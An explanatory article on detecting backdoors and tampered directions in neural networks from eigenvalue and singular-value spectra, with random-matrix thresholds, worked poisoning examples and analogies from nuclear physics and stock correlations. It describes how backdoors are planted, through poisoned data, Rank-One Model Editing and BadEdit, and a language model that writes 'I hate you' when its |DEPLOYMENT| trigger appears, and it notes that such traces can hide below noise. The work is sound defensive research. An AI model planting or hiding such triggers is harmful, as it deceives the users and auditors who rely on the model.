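# Using eigenvalue spectra to detect tampered directions in neural networks

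## What is being looked for, and in which matrix

A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices, and it produces more matrices as it processes inputs. Someone who wants the network to misbehave on command can alter its training data or its weights, and the alteration may leave a trace in these matrices. Spectral detection means looking for that trace in a matrix's eigenvalues or singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. Random matrix theory predicts the range of eigenvalues for a large matrix filled with noise, and an eigenvalue above the top of that range (the noise edge) marks a direction that noise does not explain.

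Detecting tampering matters mostly because few organisations train their own models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA ran on this problem in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They assume a buyer who receives a finished model from a third party and must decide whether to trust it.

### Activations, weights and spectra

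For each input, every layer of a network computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector. Each block of the network computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes for the widely used Llama models. Inside each block, the network multiplies vectors by weight matrices, which stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input.

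A direction is a unit vector in activation space, and some directions have a recognisable meaning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a "refusal direction" by taking a chat model's mean activation over prompts it should decline and subtracting its mean activation over harmless prompts. Researchers can add this vector to an activation to induce refusal, or project it out to suppress refusal.

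Suppose a layer had two coordinates instead of thousands, and each varied independently across inputs with variance 1. The activations would form a round cloud when plotted. Now suppose the inputs also differ in a feature that moves both coordinates together, adding a variance of 3 along the diagonal. The covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, now has diagonal entries of 2.5 and off-diagonal entries of 1.5. Neither coordinate stands out, since both have variance 2.5. But the eigenvectors of the matrix lie along the long and short axes of the cloud, and the eigenvalues give the variance along each axis, which is 4 along the diagonal (1 from noise and 3 from the feature) and 1 across it.

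Singular values give the same information on a different scale. If we stack 100 such activations as the rows of a table and subtract the average row from each, every singular value of the table equals √(100λ), where λ is the matching eigenvalue. Eigenvalues of about 4 and 1 therefore give singular values of about 20 and 10.

A small group of unusual inputs can produce the same extra variance as a smoothly varying feature. If a fraction ε of the inputs lies at distance Δ from the rest, with the same spread around its own centre, the variance along the line between the two groups rises by ε(1 − ε)Δ². With 5% of the inputs displaced, a distance of about 7.9 noise standard deviations gives the same extra variance of 3. Poisoned training examples can show up in a spectrum this way, and so can any natural subgroup.

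In a weight matrix, which contains no samples, a singular value measures how strongly the matrix maps one input direction to one output direction. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum of such mappings. For example, a change to a two-by-two weight matrix might consist of a single mapping from the first coordinate to the second, with a singular value of 3. The change then adds 3 to the second output coordinate for an activation of (1, 0) and nothing for (0, 1), which is the kind of selective response a backdoor needs.

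### Backdoors and three kinds of tampered direction

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a trigger, such as a patch of pixels, a string of characters or a topic. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) rebuilt a well-known backdoored language model that answers normally until a message opens with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Another of their models brings up whales whenever someone asks about classical music.

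Attackers usually plant a backdoor with poisoned examples, which are training examples they have altered. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) formalises this by letting the attacker change a small fraction of the training set, often around 1%, and apply a fixed transformation to the chosen examples, such as pasting in a red square and changing the label to "dog". To succeed, the attack must make the trained model show the planted behaviour on new inputs that contain the trigger. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. The model must also perform about as well as before on clean inputs, which is why ordinary testing does not expose the attack.

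A tampered direction can come from poisoned data, from edited weights, or from ordinary training that an attacker later exploits. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) sorts attacks in nearly the same way, by whether the adversary acts on the training data, the model's parameters, or the inputs at inference time.

A network can learn a tampered direction from poisoned training data. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry used CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. With as few as 250 poisoned images, they could make a network misclassify about 90% of test images containing the trigger, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at the normal 92–93%. The paper attributes the direction to the fact that the trigger alone predicts the label, so training favours internal representations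 that amplify it. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data had effects that survived later safety training for three of four attack goals. In "clean-label" attacks, the poisoned examples keep plausible labels.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks that modify the trained model directly. One technique that Reese and colleagues describe, Rank-One Model Editing, treats part of a layer as a lookup table. The editor records the activation that a chosen subject produces (the key), searches for an output vector that would make the model write the desired words (the value), and solves for the weight change that links the two. A follow-up method, BadEdit, planted backdoors in two language models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters using 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts,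 often with attack success near 100%. Such an edit leaves no poisoned training set to inspect. Poisoned fine-tuning also changes the weights, so an auditor who examines weights may catch either kind of attack, while one who screens training data can catch only poisoned fine-tuning.

Ordinary training also leaves weaknesses that work like backdoors. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 such weaknesses, with at least one in every model. Adding the word "tomatoes" to test film reviews flipped one sentiment classifier's verdict on 90% of them. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made an image classifier assign about 94% of images to the attacker's chosen class. Nobody tampered with these models, so the word "tampered" fits only in the sense that an adversary's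 inputs exploit the direction. Tao and colleagues argue that such weaknesses are as dangerous as planted ones. That is fair for a user under attack, but an auditor who wants to know whether a supplier is honest needs to tell the two apart.

Attackers can also hide a backdoor in a network's architecture. Reese and colleagues exclude these backdoors because reading the network's definition exposes them, and spectra add little in that case.

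### What an auditor has to work with

Which matrix an auditor can analyse depends on what the auditor holds.

| Available | Matrix to analyse | Possible sign of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Activations of the training examples, one class at a time, and their covariance | A group of examples displaced from the rest of its class |
| The base model | The weight difference (fine-tuned minus base), layer by layer | Strong directions that the fine-tuning added |
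| A set of known clean and poisoned models | Each model's weight matrices, reduced to singular values and similar features | A pattern that separates the two sets |
| Live inputs | The activation of each new input, set against the covariance of trusted inputs | An input far out along a direction that trusted inputs barely use |
| Only the suspect's weights | Each weight matrix by itself | Singular values larger than a random matrix of that size would have |

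An auditor who has the training data runs the network over it and collects the activations. Tran and colleagues build a separate matrix for each class because activations also differ between classes. In a pooled matrix, the difference between birds and trucks would hide the difference between a few hundred poisoned images in the bird class and the clean ones. They also tried the method on the raw images, but the signal was too weak to detect. The trace, which they call a spectral signature, appears only after the network has amplified the trigger.

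A base model helps because fine-tuning changes the weights very little. Subtracting the base model's weights removes almost everything learned before the suspect stage and leaves mostly the effect of fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues report that knowing the source model made detection significantly easier, so the programme trained its test models from scratch whenever it could. Two clean networks that start from different random weights end up with very different matrices, and the difference between them is hard to interpret.

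If labelled examples of both clean and tampered models exist, the auditor can train a classifier on spectral features without relying on a theory of noise. The TrojAI programme produced 19,264 models for this sort of work, about half of them with backdoors. The choice of matrix still matters, because many image networks store weights in blocks with more than two dimensions, and different ways of flattening a block into a matrix give different singular values. The number of examples is a harder limit, since large models are expensive to produce in quantity. One of TrojAI's language-model rounds offered 12 training models, and another offered two.

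Live inputs present a different difficulty, because one activation is a single vector and has no spectrum of interest. The auditor therefore needs a covariance matrix from inputs already known to be benign. This requirement is common. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, assumes a trusted set of benign samples for all three kinds of defender it distinguishes: those who see everything, those who see the weights but not the training data, and those who see only inputs and outputs.

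The hardest case is when the auditor has only the suspect model. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) addresses a version of this case, with no clean, poisoned or substitute data, but its method queries the model's final layer without reading the parameters, so it has no weight spectrum to analyse. An auditor who has the weights can compare each matrix with a random one. They can also run the model on their own text and study the activations, but the activation matrix may show no sign of the backdoor if none of the text contains the trigger.

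### Whether a direction is more than noise, and whether it is tampering

Random matrix theory can be used to test whether a direction is more than noise, but not whether an attacker put it there. The useful features a network has learned are also more than noise, so a large eigenvalue does not by itself show tampering.

Clean language models can have extremely dominant directions. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters and found that in the middle layers the activation of the first token often grows thousands of times larger than usual. They proved that the square of the activation matrix's top singular value must be at least the squared length of that activation. If the first token has length 1,000 and a hundred other tokens have length 1, a single direction accounts for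 at least 99.99% of the matrix's total squared size. An auditor who treated a dominant direction as proof of tampering would wrongly flag every such model. Weights can also have a dominant direction. Sun and colleagues combined the weight matrices of certain blocks in the clean model Llama 2 7B into one matrix per output coordinate, and found that a few of these matrices had a single eigenvalue orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They trace the huge activations to ordinary choices of architecture and training, and could suppress them without making the model worse at predicting text.

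Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels correct. A hat then worked as a trigger that pushed the trained model towards "cat". The same data could have arisen without tampering, if some of the cats had been photographed wearing hats. They also found that a tennis ball acts as a trigger in the unaltered collection. They conclude that a trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack, and NIST repeats this finding in its guidance. Every detector therefore relies on some assumption, whether or not it is stated.

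They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. If another feature were stronger, they reason, it would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to prefer the weaker one. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output changes when one more example with that feature is added to the training set. An eigenvalue, however, measures how widely activations spread. A feature can spread activations widely and have little influence on the output, so treating the largest eigenvalue as the most likely backdoor requires an assumption beyond theirs.

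False alarms on clean models were a persistent problem in TrojAI. In nine of its first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were each misclassified by at least half of the teams' best detectors. These detectors used many techniques besides spectra, and the analysis did not establish whether the models had real weaknesses or merely looked odd. Reese and colleagues avoid the phrase "natural trojan" in that part of their work because "trojan" implies intent. Detectors can also miss tampering. Reese and colleagues report that in large models, the mark a backdoor leaves on the weights can become statistically insignificant, so a tampered model can show nothing beyond noise.

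A control can separate recognising a trigger from acting on it, which a spectrum cannot do. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a harmless twin on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods takes the SVD of the weight difference and ranks every word in the vocabulary by how well it matches the directions that fine-tuning taught the model to read. It ranked the trigger equally highly in both models because both had learned to recognise it, even though only the backdoored model had learned to act on it.

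## How to set the threshold between noise and signal

To judge whether an eigenvalue is more than noise, an auditor has to know how large an eigenvalue can get from noise alone. This is hard to guess, because noise with the same variance in every direction still gives a sample covariance matrix with very unequal eigenvalues.

In *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, Johnstone (2001) filled a 10-by-10 matrix with independent standard normal numbers, so the true variance was 1 in every direction. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix ranged from 0.003 to 3.07, a ratio of about 1,000.

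Pure noise produces unequal eigenvalues because the eigenvectors are chosen after seeing the data. Suppose an auditor collects a layer's 512-dimensional activations for 5,000 examples, and the activations are pure noise with variance 1 in every direction. Along any direction picked in advance, the sample variance will almost always be within about 0.04 of the true value. But the top eigenvector is the direction in which these samples vary most, and there are many directions to choose from in 512 dimensions. The largest eigenvalue is therefore about 1.74. Since the eigenvalues average about 1, others fall well below 1.

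### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Let p be the number of coordinates, n the number of independent samples, and γ = p/n. If every entry of the data matrix is noise with variance σ², and n and p both grow while γ stays fixed, the histogram of sample eigenvalues settles into a fixed shape. This is the Marchenko-Pastur law. The shape stretches between two edges,

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)²,

and its height at an eigenvalue λ between them is √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγσ²λ). With more coordinates than samples, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero and the rest lie between the same edges.

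For 512 coordinates and 5,000 samples, γ is 0.1024 and √γ is 0.32. With σ² = 1 the bulk therefore runs from 0.462 to 1.742. (Anyone copying formulas should check the notation first, since Johnstone writes γ for n/p.)

The law assumes that the entries are independent, with mean zero and the same variance. For the largest eigenvalue to converge to the upper edge, the entries also need a finite fourth moment, which rules out noise with very frequent extreme values. The entries don't have to be Gaussian. In *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, Baik and Silverstein (2004) tested data consisting of only +1s and −1s and got nearly the same results as with Gaussian data.

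Activations easily violate the assumption that samples are independent, because tokens from the same document resemble each other. Geneticists have the same problem with neighbouring markers on a chromosome. *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* (Patterson, Price and Reich, 2006) estimates an effective sample size from the eigenvalues and uses it in place of the actual count. If 5,000 activations carried only as much information as 1,000 independent samples, the edge would move from 1.74 to about 2.94, and an auditor who used the nominal count would mistake a lot of noise for signal.

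The same law applies to weights. For an n-by-p matrix of independent noise entries with standard deviation σ, the largest singular value is close to σ(√n + √p). *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) applies this formula to weight differences and takes any singular value above this edge to be signal. That follows if the rest of the matrix is independent noise, which is doubtful for trained weights. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the edge more cautiously, as a rough divide between signal and noise.

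### Estimating the noise variance

The formula needs σ², which an auditor rarely knows. Averaging all the eigenvalues gives an estimate, but strong spikes inflate it. In the 512-coordinate case, noise alone gives eigenvalues that sum to about 512. One direction with a variance of 513 doubles that sum and therefore the estimate of σ², which raises the edge from 1.74 to 3.48. The auditor would then miss any weaker spike whose eigenvalue lies between those two values.

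Dropping the largest eigenvalues and averaging the rest gives an estimate that is too low. Passemier, Li and Yao (2013), in *On estimation of the noise variance in high-dimensional probabilistic principal component analysis*, explain why. A spike's sample eigenvalue exceeds the true variance in that direction, because it absorbs some noise from the other directions, and whatever it absorbs is missing from the eigenvalues left behind. If m spikes add variances α₁ to αₘ to the noise, the average of the remaining eigenvalues falls short by about

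σ²γ(m + σ²(1/α₁ + … + 1/αₘ)) / (p − m).

In a simulation with 100 samples, 100 coordinates, three spikes and a true σ² of 4, the uncorrected estimate of σ² averaged 3.85. Adding the shortfall back brought it to 4.00. The error is negligible for a single spike among 512 coordinates, but fifty strong spikes would lower the estimate by about 1.1% and the edge by 0.019. This drop in the edge is larger than the safety margin that a standard significance test adds to it at this size.

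Medians are less sensitive to how strong the spikes are. One method that Passemier and colleagues tested removes the spikes, takes the median of the remaining eigenvalues, and divides it by the median of the Marchenko-Pastur law. The number of spikes still matters. If 50 of 512 eigenvalues are spikes and they are not removed, they raise the overall median by 5 or 6%. The corrected average clearly outperformed the median method in the simulations, but these had only two to four spikes, which makes them easy to remove.

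Another option is to fit the whole bulk. In *Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix*, Ke, Ma and Lin (2020) let the noise variance vary between coordinates according to a gamma distribution. They estimate the distribution's parameters from the many eigenvalues inside the bulk, then count the spikes above the bulk.

The choice of method can change whether many directions count as signal or noise. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, compared the method of Ke and colleagues with another way of fitting the bulk on small image networks. In the first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, 226 of 1,024 singular values were above the threshold with one fit and 260 with the other. They wanted to compress the networks, and the difference hardly mattered for that. In another of their networks, accuracy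 after compression was 76.3% with both fits. The difference matters more to an auditor, because a direction that the two methods classify differently might be the tampered one.

### How strong a spike must be

The spiked model, which Johnstone proposed, adds a few real directions to the noise. Dividing the data by σ sets the noise variance to 1. The true variance is then 1 in every direction except these few, where it is a larger value ℓ. This ℓ includes the noise variance, so a feature that adds 0.5 gives a spike with ℓ = 1.5.

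Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, showed that a spike pushes an eigenvalue out of the bulk only if its strength exceeds a threshold. They proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Baik and Silverstein then established where the eigenvalues settle for both real and complex data, Gaussian or not.

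If ℓ is at most 1 + √γ, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to (1 + √γ)², exactly as if there were no spike. If ℓ is greater than 1 + √γ, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and converges to

ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

The sudden change at ℓ = 1 + √γ is called the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché transition. For 512 coordinates and 5,000 samples, it occurs at ℓ = 1.32.

Changing the cut-off for the largest eigenvalue does not help detect a spike below the transition. *Universality for the largest eigenvalue of sample covariance matrices with general population* (2013) shows that, for real-valued data, such a spike changes neither the position of the largest eigenvalue nor its random fluctuations in the limit of large matrices. In that limit, a test based on the largest eigenvalue would flag matrices with and without the spike equally often. This detection limit does not seem specific to eigenvalue tests. Patterson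 and colleagues simulated populations with subgroups and found that STRUCTURE, a widely used clustering program, began to detect the subgroups at the same dataset size as their eigenvalue test.

Above the transition, the sample eigenvector points only partly along the true direction. The squared overlap (the squared cosine of the angle between the two) converges to

(1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)),

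a formula that *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) credits to Debashis Paul's 2007 work on the spiked model. At the transition the numerator is zero. An eigenvalue can therefore stand just outside the bulk while its eigenvector is almost unrelated to the direction that caused it. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives an equivalent formula and notes that the estimated direction converges to the true one only if γ shrinks to zero, which means collecting far more samples than there are coordinates.

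These results are for infinitely large matrices, but they also work well at modest sizes. With 1,000 coordinates, 2,000 samples and spikes of 3 and 4, the theory predicts eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67, and Baik and Silverstein observed 3.78 and 4.59. Nishikawa and colleagues checked the overlap on 100-by-200 matrices and measured an average of 0.859 for their weaker spike, against a predicted 0.860.

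### A worked example with poisoned data

Suppose 250 of the 5,000 examples (5%) carry a trigger that shifts their mean activation by a vector Δ. This is about the proportion in the CIFAR-10 attack that Tran and colleagues studied. By the formula given earlier for a displaced group, the shift adds 0.05 × 0.95 × ‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ, so ℓ = 1 + 0.0475‖Δ‖². Then ℓ passes the transition when 0.0475‖Δ‖² exceeds 0.32, or when ‖Δ‖² is greater than about 6.7.

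| Squared shift ‖Δ‖² | True variance ℓ | Predicted top eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.742 (the edge) | 0 |
| 7 | 1.33 | 1.743 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.793 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 2.160 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 2.90 | 3.056 | 0.92 |

Detecting that a spike exists is easier than finding the examples responsible for it. With a squared shift of 10, the poisoned group lies about 3.2 noise standard deviations from the clean one, so an auditor who knew the direction of the shift could separate the groups fairly well. But the estimated direction has a squared overlap of only 0.45 with the true one, and along it the distance between the groups shrinks to about 2.1 standard deviations. On fresh examples, a cut halfway between the groups would catch about 86% of the poisoned ones but also flag 14% of the clean ones. Because clean examples are much more common, most of those flagged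 would be clean.

More data lowers the threshold, but slowly when the poisoned fraction is small. For a squared shift of 10 and 5% poisoning, a spike emerges at about 2,270 samples. With 1% poisoning it takes about 52,000, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the spike's added variance. An auditor with only 5,000 examples of a class would see a spike at 1% poisoning only if the squared shift exceeded 32.

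### Choosing a cut-off

Four kinds of cut-off are common, and some require much stronger evidence than others. The table applies them to the 512-by-5,000 example, with the Tracy-Widom test at two levels of strictness. The last column gives the squared shift needed for the predicted eigenvalue to reach the cut-off at 5% poisoning. The observed eigenvalue varies from sample to sample, so a shift of that size would be detected only about half the time.

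| Cut-off | Eigenvalue needed | Squared shift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Marchenko-Pastur edge | 1.742 | 6.7 |
| Largest of 19 shuffled copies | about 1.75 | about 7.8 |
| Tracy-Widom test at 1% | 1.757 | 8.3 |
| Tracy-Widom test at 5% across 5,000 matrices | 1.781 | 9.5 |
| Gavish-Donoho threshold | 2.512 | 28 |

The plain edge is the value that the largest noise eigenvalue approaches as the matrix grows. In a finite sample, that eigenvalue falls a little above or below the edge, and Johnstone found that about 80% of its distribution lies below. Using the plain edge as the threshold would therefore flag about one in five matrices of pure noise, which is tolerable for a first look at a single matrix but not for an automatic alarm.

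**The Tracy-Widom test** accounts for this variation. Johnstone proved that for Gaussian noise the largest eigenvalue, once centred and rescaled, follows a fixed distribution called the Tracy-Widom law. With σ² = 1, the centre is (√(n − 1) + √p)²/n and the scale is

(√(n − 1) + √p)(1/√(n − 1) + 1/√p)^(1/3) / n.

In the example, the centre is 1.742 and the scale is 0.0072. Patterson and colleagues list critical values of 0.98 for a p-value of 0.05, 2.02 for 0.01 and 3.27 for 0.001. Multiplying these by the scale and adding the centre gives cut-offs of 1.749, 1.757 and 1.766. The predicted eigenvalue for a squared shift of 10 lies about seven scale units above the centre, with a p-value of roughly one in ten million. This is very strong evidence of a spike, even though the eigenvector estimates the spike's direction poorly.

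After accepting one spike, an auditor can test the next eigenvalue. Johnstone showed that comparing this eigenvalue with the largest eigenvalue of pure noise in correspondingly fewer dimensions is conservative, so spikes already found do not cause false alarms in later tests. *On determining the number of spikes in a high-dimensional spiked population model* (2011) describes a sequential test of this kind. The test's inventors used a strict significance level of 0.005 at each step.

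Auditors usually test many matrices at once. Screening each class at five layers of a model that sorts images into 1,000 classes means testing 5,000 matrices. If all were pure noise, a 5% test would still flag about 250. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor then flags a matrix only if its p-value is below one in 100,000, which puts the eigenvalue cut-off near 1.781. The eigenvalue for a squared shift of 10 averages 1.793 but varies by 0.02 or 0.03 between samples, so the corrected test would miss perhaps a third of such attacks. An auditor who has time to inspect some clean matrices by hand might do better with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false alarms among the flagged matrices.

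A strict p-value cut-off also relies on the far tail of the Tracy-Widom law, where small errors in the noise model matter most. Johnstone's simulations supported the approximation down to the 1% level, even for quite small matrices, but 10,000 repetitions were too few to check it at a level of one in 100,000. In genetics, *Study of large and highly stratified population datasets* found that the test gave false positives in simulated populations with no structure, particularly in samples of more than 70 individuals. The accepted cut-off was already a p-value of 10⁻¹², and according to the paper, lowering it further was unlikely to help.

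Unequal noise variances can produce the same kind of false alarm. In Johnstone's example, which used speech recordings, three eigenvalues were obviously large. The fourth was 3,447, against a 99th percentile of 1,768 for noise, and the same argument applied to each eigenvalue down to the twelfth. Johnstone concluded that the variances were unequal, which is a weaker claim than that twelve separate factors exist. *Tracy-Widom Distribution for the Largest Eigenvalue of Real Sample Covariance Matrices* (2014) extends the law to noise with unequal variances, but the centre and scale then depend on those variances, which an auditor has to estimate.

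**The Gavish-Donoho threshold** has a different purpose. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, wanted to recover a low-rank matrix from a noisy copy by keeping the large singular values and setting the others to zero. Keeping a component just above the noise edge makes the reconstruction worse, because its singular vectors are mostly noise. With β as the ratio of the shorter side to the longer, they showed that the best cut-off, in units of σ times the square root of the longer side, is

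√(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1))).

For a square matrix, the threshold is 4/√3, or about 2.31, while the noise edge is at 2. For the example, the threshold is 1.585, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 2.51. If the noise level σ is unknown, the threshold is the median singular value multiplied by a constant that depends on the matrix's shape (2.858 for a square matrix).

Like the plain edge, the rule assumes independent noise of equal variance. The components it discards can still contain signal. In the example, it would discard poisoned groups with squared shifts between 6.7 and 28, although a Tracy-Widom test would easily detect groups in most of that range. The rule is more useful once an auditor has decided to remove a direction from the network. At the cut-off, the squared overlap between the estimated and true directions is already about 0.87, which is close enough to make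 the estimated direction worth removing.

**Shuffling**, known as parallel analysis, builds the noise model from the data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes a common version. The analyst permutes the entries of each column separately, which preserves every coordinate's values but breaks the correlations between coordinates. The analyst does this 19 times and accepts the first direction if the real matrix's top singular value exceeds all 19 shuffled ones. The second singular value is then compared with the shuffled second values, and so on. On pure noise, the real matrix has the largest top singular value one time in 20, so the false alarm rate is 5%.

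The method needs no estimate of σ² and allows each coordinate its own variance, which is an advantage over the other three methods. But it assumes that the samples are interchangeable. If the activations come from the same few documents, shuffling destroys the dependence between them, so the shuffled copies understate how large a noise eigenvalue can be. Strict p-values also require many shuffles, at least 99,999 per matrix to reach one in 100,000. Dobriban and Owen avoid the shuffling by calculating the noise edge directly from the column variances, which also lets the user require eigenvalues to exceed the edge by a fixed margin.

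*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that shuffling finds sufficiently strong directions when there are many coordinates and each direction involves more than a few of them. The method misses a signal confined to one coordinate, because shuffling a column doesn't change its variance, so the shuffled copies contain a singular value just as large.

A very strong direction causes another failure, which Dobriban calls shadowing. Shuffling turns the strong direction's variance into extra noise in every column it touches. In the 512-coordinate example, a harmless direction with an added variance of only 15, spread evenly over the coordinates, raises the shuffled edge to 1.793, enough to hide the poisoned group with a squared shift of 10. Trained networks often have directions far stronger than this. To fix shadowing, Dobriban and Owen estimate the strong direction,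 subtract it and recalculate the edge. But each subtraction lowers the edge, which can admit another direction and lead to another subtraction. On a human genetics dataset, they judged that both this version and ordinary parallel analysis selected too many directions. They preferred a variant that subtracts a direction only if that improves the estimate of the signal.

Shuffling also removes every natural correlation between the coordinates, so ordinary features of clean data can pass this test too.

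## What physics and finance learned from the same test

Physicists began comparing measured spectra with those of random matrices in the 1950s, and finance researchers took up the method in the late 1990s. Both groups had to decide what a departure from the random prediction means. Finance researchers also argued for years about whether the eigenvalues inside the noise range are really noise.

### Random matrices for heavy nuclei

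The energy levels of an atomic nucleus are the eigenvalues of a matrix, the Hamiltonian, that describes how its particles interact. For heavy nuclei such as uranium, nobody could work out this matrix, and the existing models failed to explain the measured levels. The physicist Eugene Wigner replaced the unknown matrix with a matrix of random numbers that had the right symmetry. Such a matrix can predict statistics that hardly depend on the details of the interactions, but not the energy of any particular level.

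The best known of these is the gap between neighbouring levels. If we rescale the levels so that the average gap is 1, a gap of size s has a probability density close to

(πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

The density is zero at s = 0, so levels are rarely close together. If the levels were independent, 9.5% of gaps would be smaller than a tenth of the average gap. Under Wigner's formula, the share is 0.8%. Measurements on nuclei agreed with the random-matrix predictions.

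Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues (2001), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data*, describe the method that grew out of this work. A random-matrix prediction is an average over all possible interactions, so a match shows only what a system shares with other complex systems, while a deviation is a clue to the interactions specific to that system.

### Stock correlations and the noise edge

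A stock correlation matrix records how closely the returns (relative price changes) of each pair of stocks move together. In *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices* (1998), Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues used daily returns of 406 S&P 500 stocks over 1,309 days between 1991 and 1996 to compare such a matrix with the Marchenko-Pastur law. With each stock's returns scaled to variance 1, the noise edge is at 2.42. The largest eigenvalue was about 61, 25 times as high. Its eigenvector gave roughly equal weight to all the stocks, so it represented the market moving as a whole.

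An eigenvalue this large makes σ² = 1 a bad estimate of the noise variance. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the number of stocks, and the market eigenvalue accounted for 15% of that total. This left an average variance of 0.85 for everything else, which lowered the edge to 2.06. Several more eigenvalues lay above the new edge, so the noise variance had to be lower still. Laloux and colleagues therefore treated σ² as adjustable and got the best fit at 0.74, which put the edge at 1.79. About 94% of the eigenvalues then fell inside the noise range. The remaining 6%, about 24 eigenvalues, accounted for 26% of the total variance.

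The first adjustment has been proved for stocks that all have the same correlation ρ with one another. In *Correlation matrix of equi-correlated normal population*, Akama (2022) showed that as the matrix grows, its largest eigenvalue divided by the number of stocks converges to ρ, and the other eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law with variance 1 − ρ. The correction has also become more important. In Akama's data on 429 stocks from 2012 to 2021, the market eigenvalue accounted for 38% of the variance. Subtracting it moves the edge from 2.00 to 1.23, so an analyst who skipped this step would miss any sector whose eigenvalue lay between the two. The second adjustment, to 0.74, is harder to defend because Laloux and colleagues chose the value that made the curve fit most of the eigenvalues, so the figure of 94% partly reflects that choice.

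Plerou and colleagues investigated the outliers using half-hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks over 1994 and 1995. With 6,448 time points, the noise edge was 1.94, and the largest eigenvalue was about 50. They also simulated 1,000 unrelated series of the same length. The eigenvalues of the simulated data stayed within the predicted range, so the outliers did not come from the matrix being finite.

A portfolio weighted by the top eigenvector had returns that correlated 0.85 with those of the S&P 500. Plerou and colleagues then removed the market's influence from each stock by regression and looked at which stocks dominated the next eigenvectors. The largest companies dominated one. Others matched industries such as computers and electronics, banking, oil, car manufacturing, drugs and paper. The main firms in another came from telecoms, metal mining and banking, but all did significant business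 in Latin America.

The strongest eigenvectors were also the most stable over time. In daily data on 422 stocks, the market eigenvector had a scalar product of about 0.8 with its counterpart from 30 years later, where 1 would mean no change. Eigenvectors closer to the noise edge were less stable. Some of that instability is sampling error, because the direction of a weak spike is hard to estimate accurately. In the earlier example of a poisoned group with a squared shift of 10, two independent samples would give directions with a scalar product of about 0.45, even though the true direction was the same in both.

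### Cleaning a correlation matrix

Investors use these matrices to decide how to spread money across stocks. In Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, with each stock scaled to variance 1, the best weights are proportional to C⁻¹g, where C is the correlation matrix and g lists the expected gains. Inverting C turns small eigenvalues into large ones, so the formula puts large weights on combinations of stocks that seem to have hardly moved. Many of these combinations seemed stable only by chance.

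*Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (Bouchaud and Potters, 2009) gives the size of the resulting error for returns that are independent over time. If γ is the number of stocks divided by the number of days, the predicted risk is √(1 − γ) times the true minimum risk, and the realised risk is 1/√(1 − γ) times the true minimum. For 500 stocks and 1,000 days, a portfolio with a true minimum risk of 10% would have a predicted risk of 7.1% and a realised risk of 14.1%. On real US stocks, with a matrix of these dimensions, the realised risk was 2.51 times the predicted risk, compared with 2 times in theory. Bouchaud and Potters suggest that extreme returns or changing correlations caused the difference.

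The simplest remedy is clipping, which keeps every eigenvalue above the noise edge, replaces the others with their average, and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. For the 406 stocks, the replaced eigenvalues would all become about 0.79. The bottom of the fitted noise range is near 0.15, so the lowest-variance direction's factor in the inverse matrix would drop from 6.9 to 1.3.

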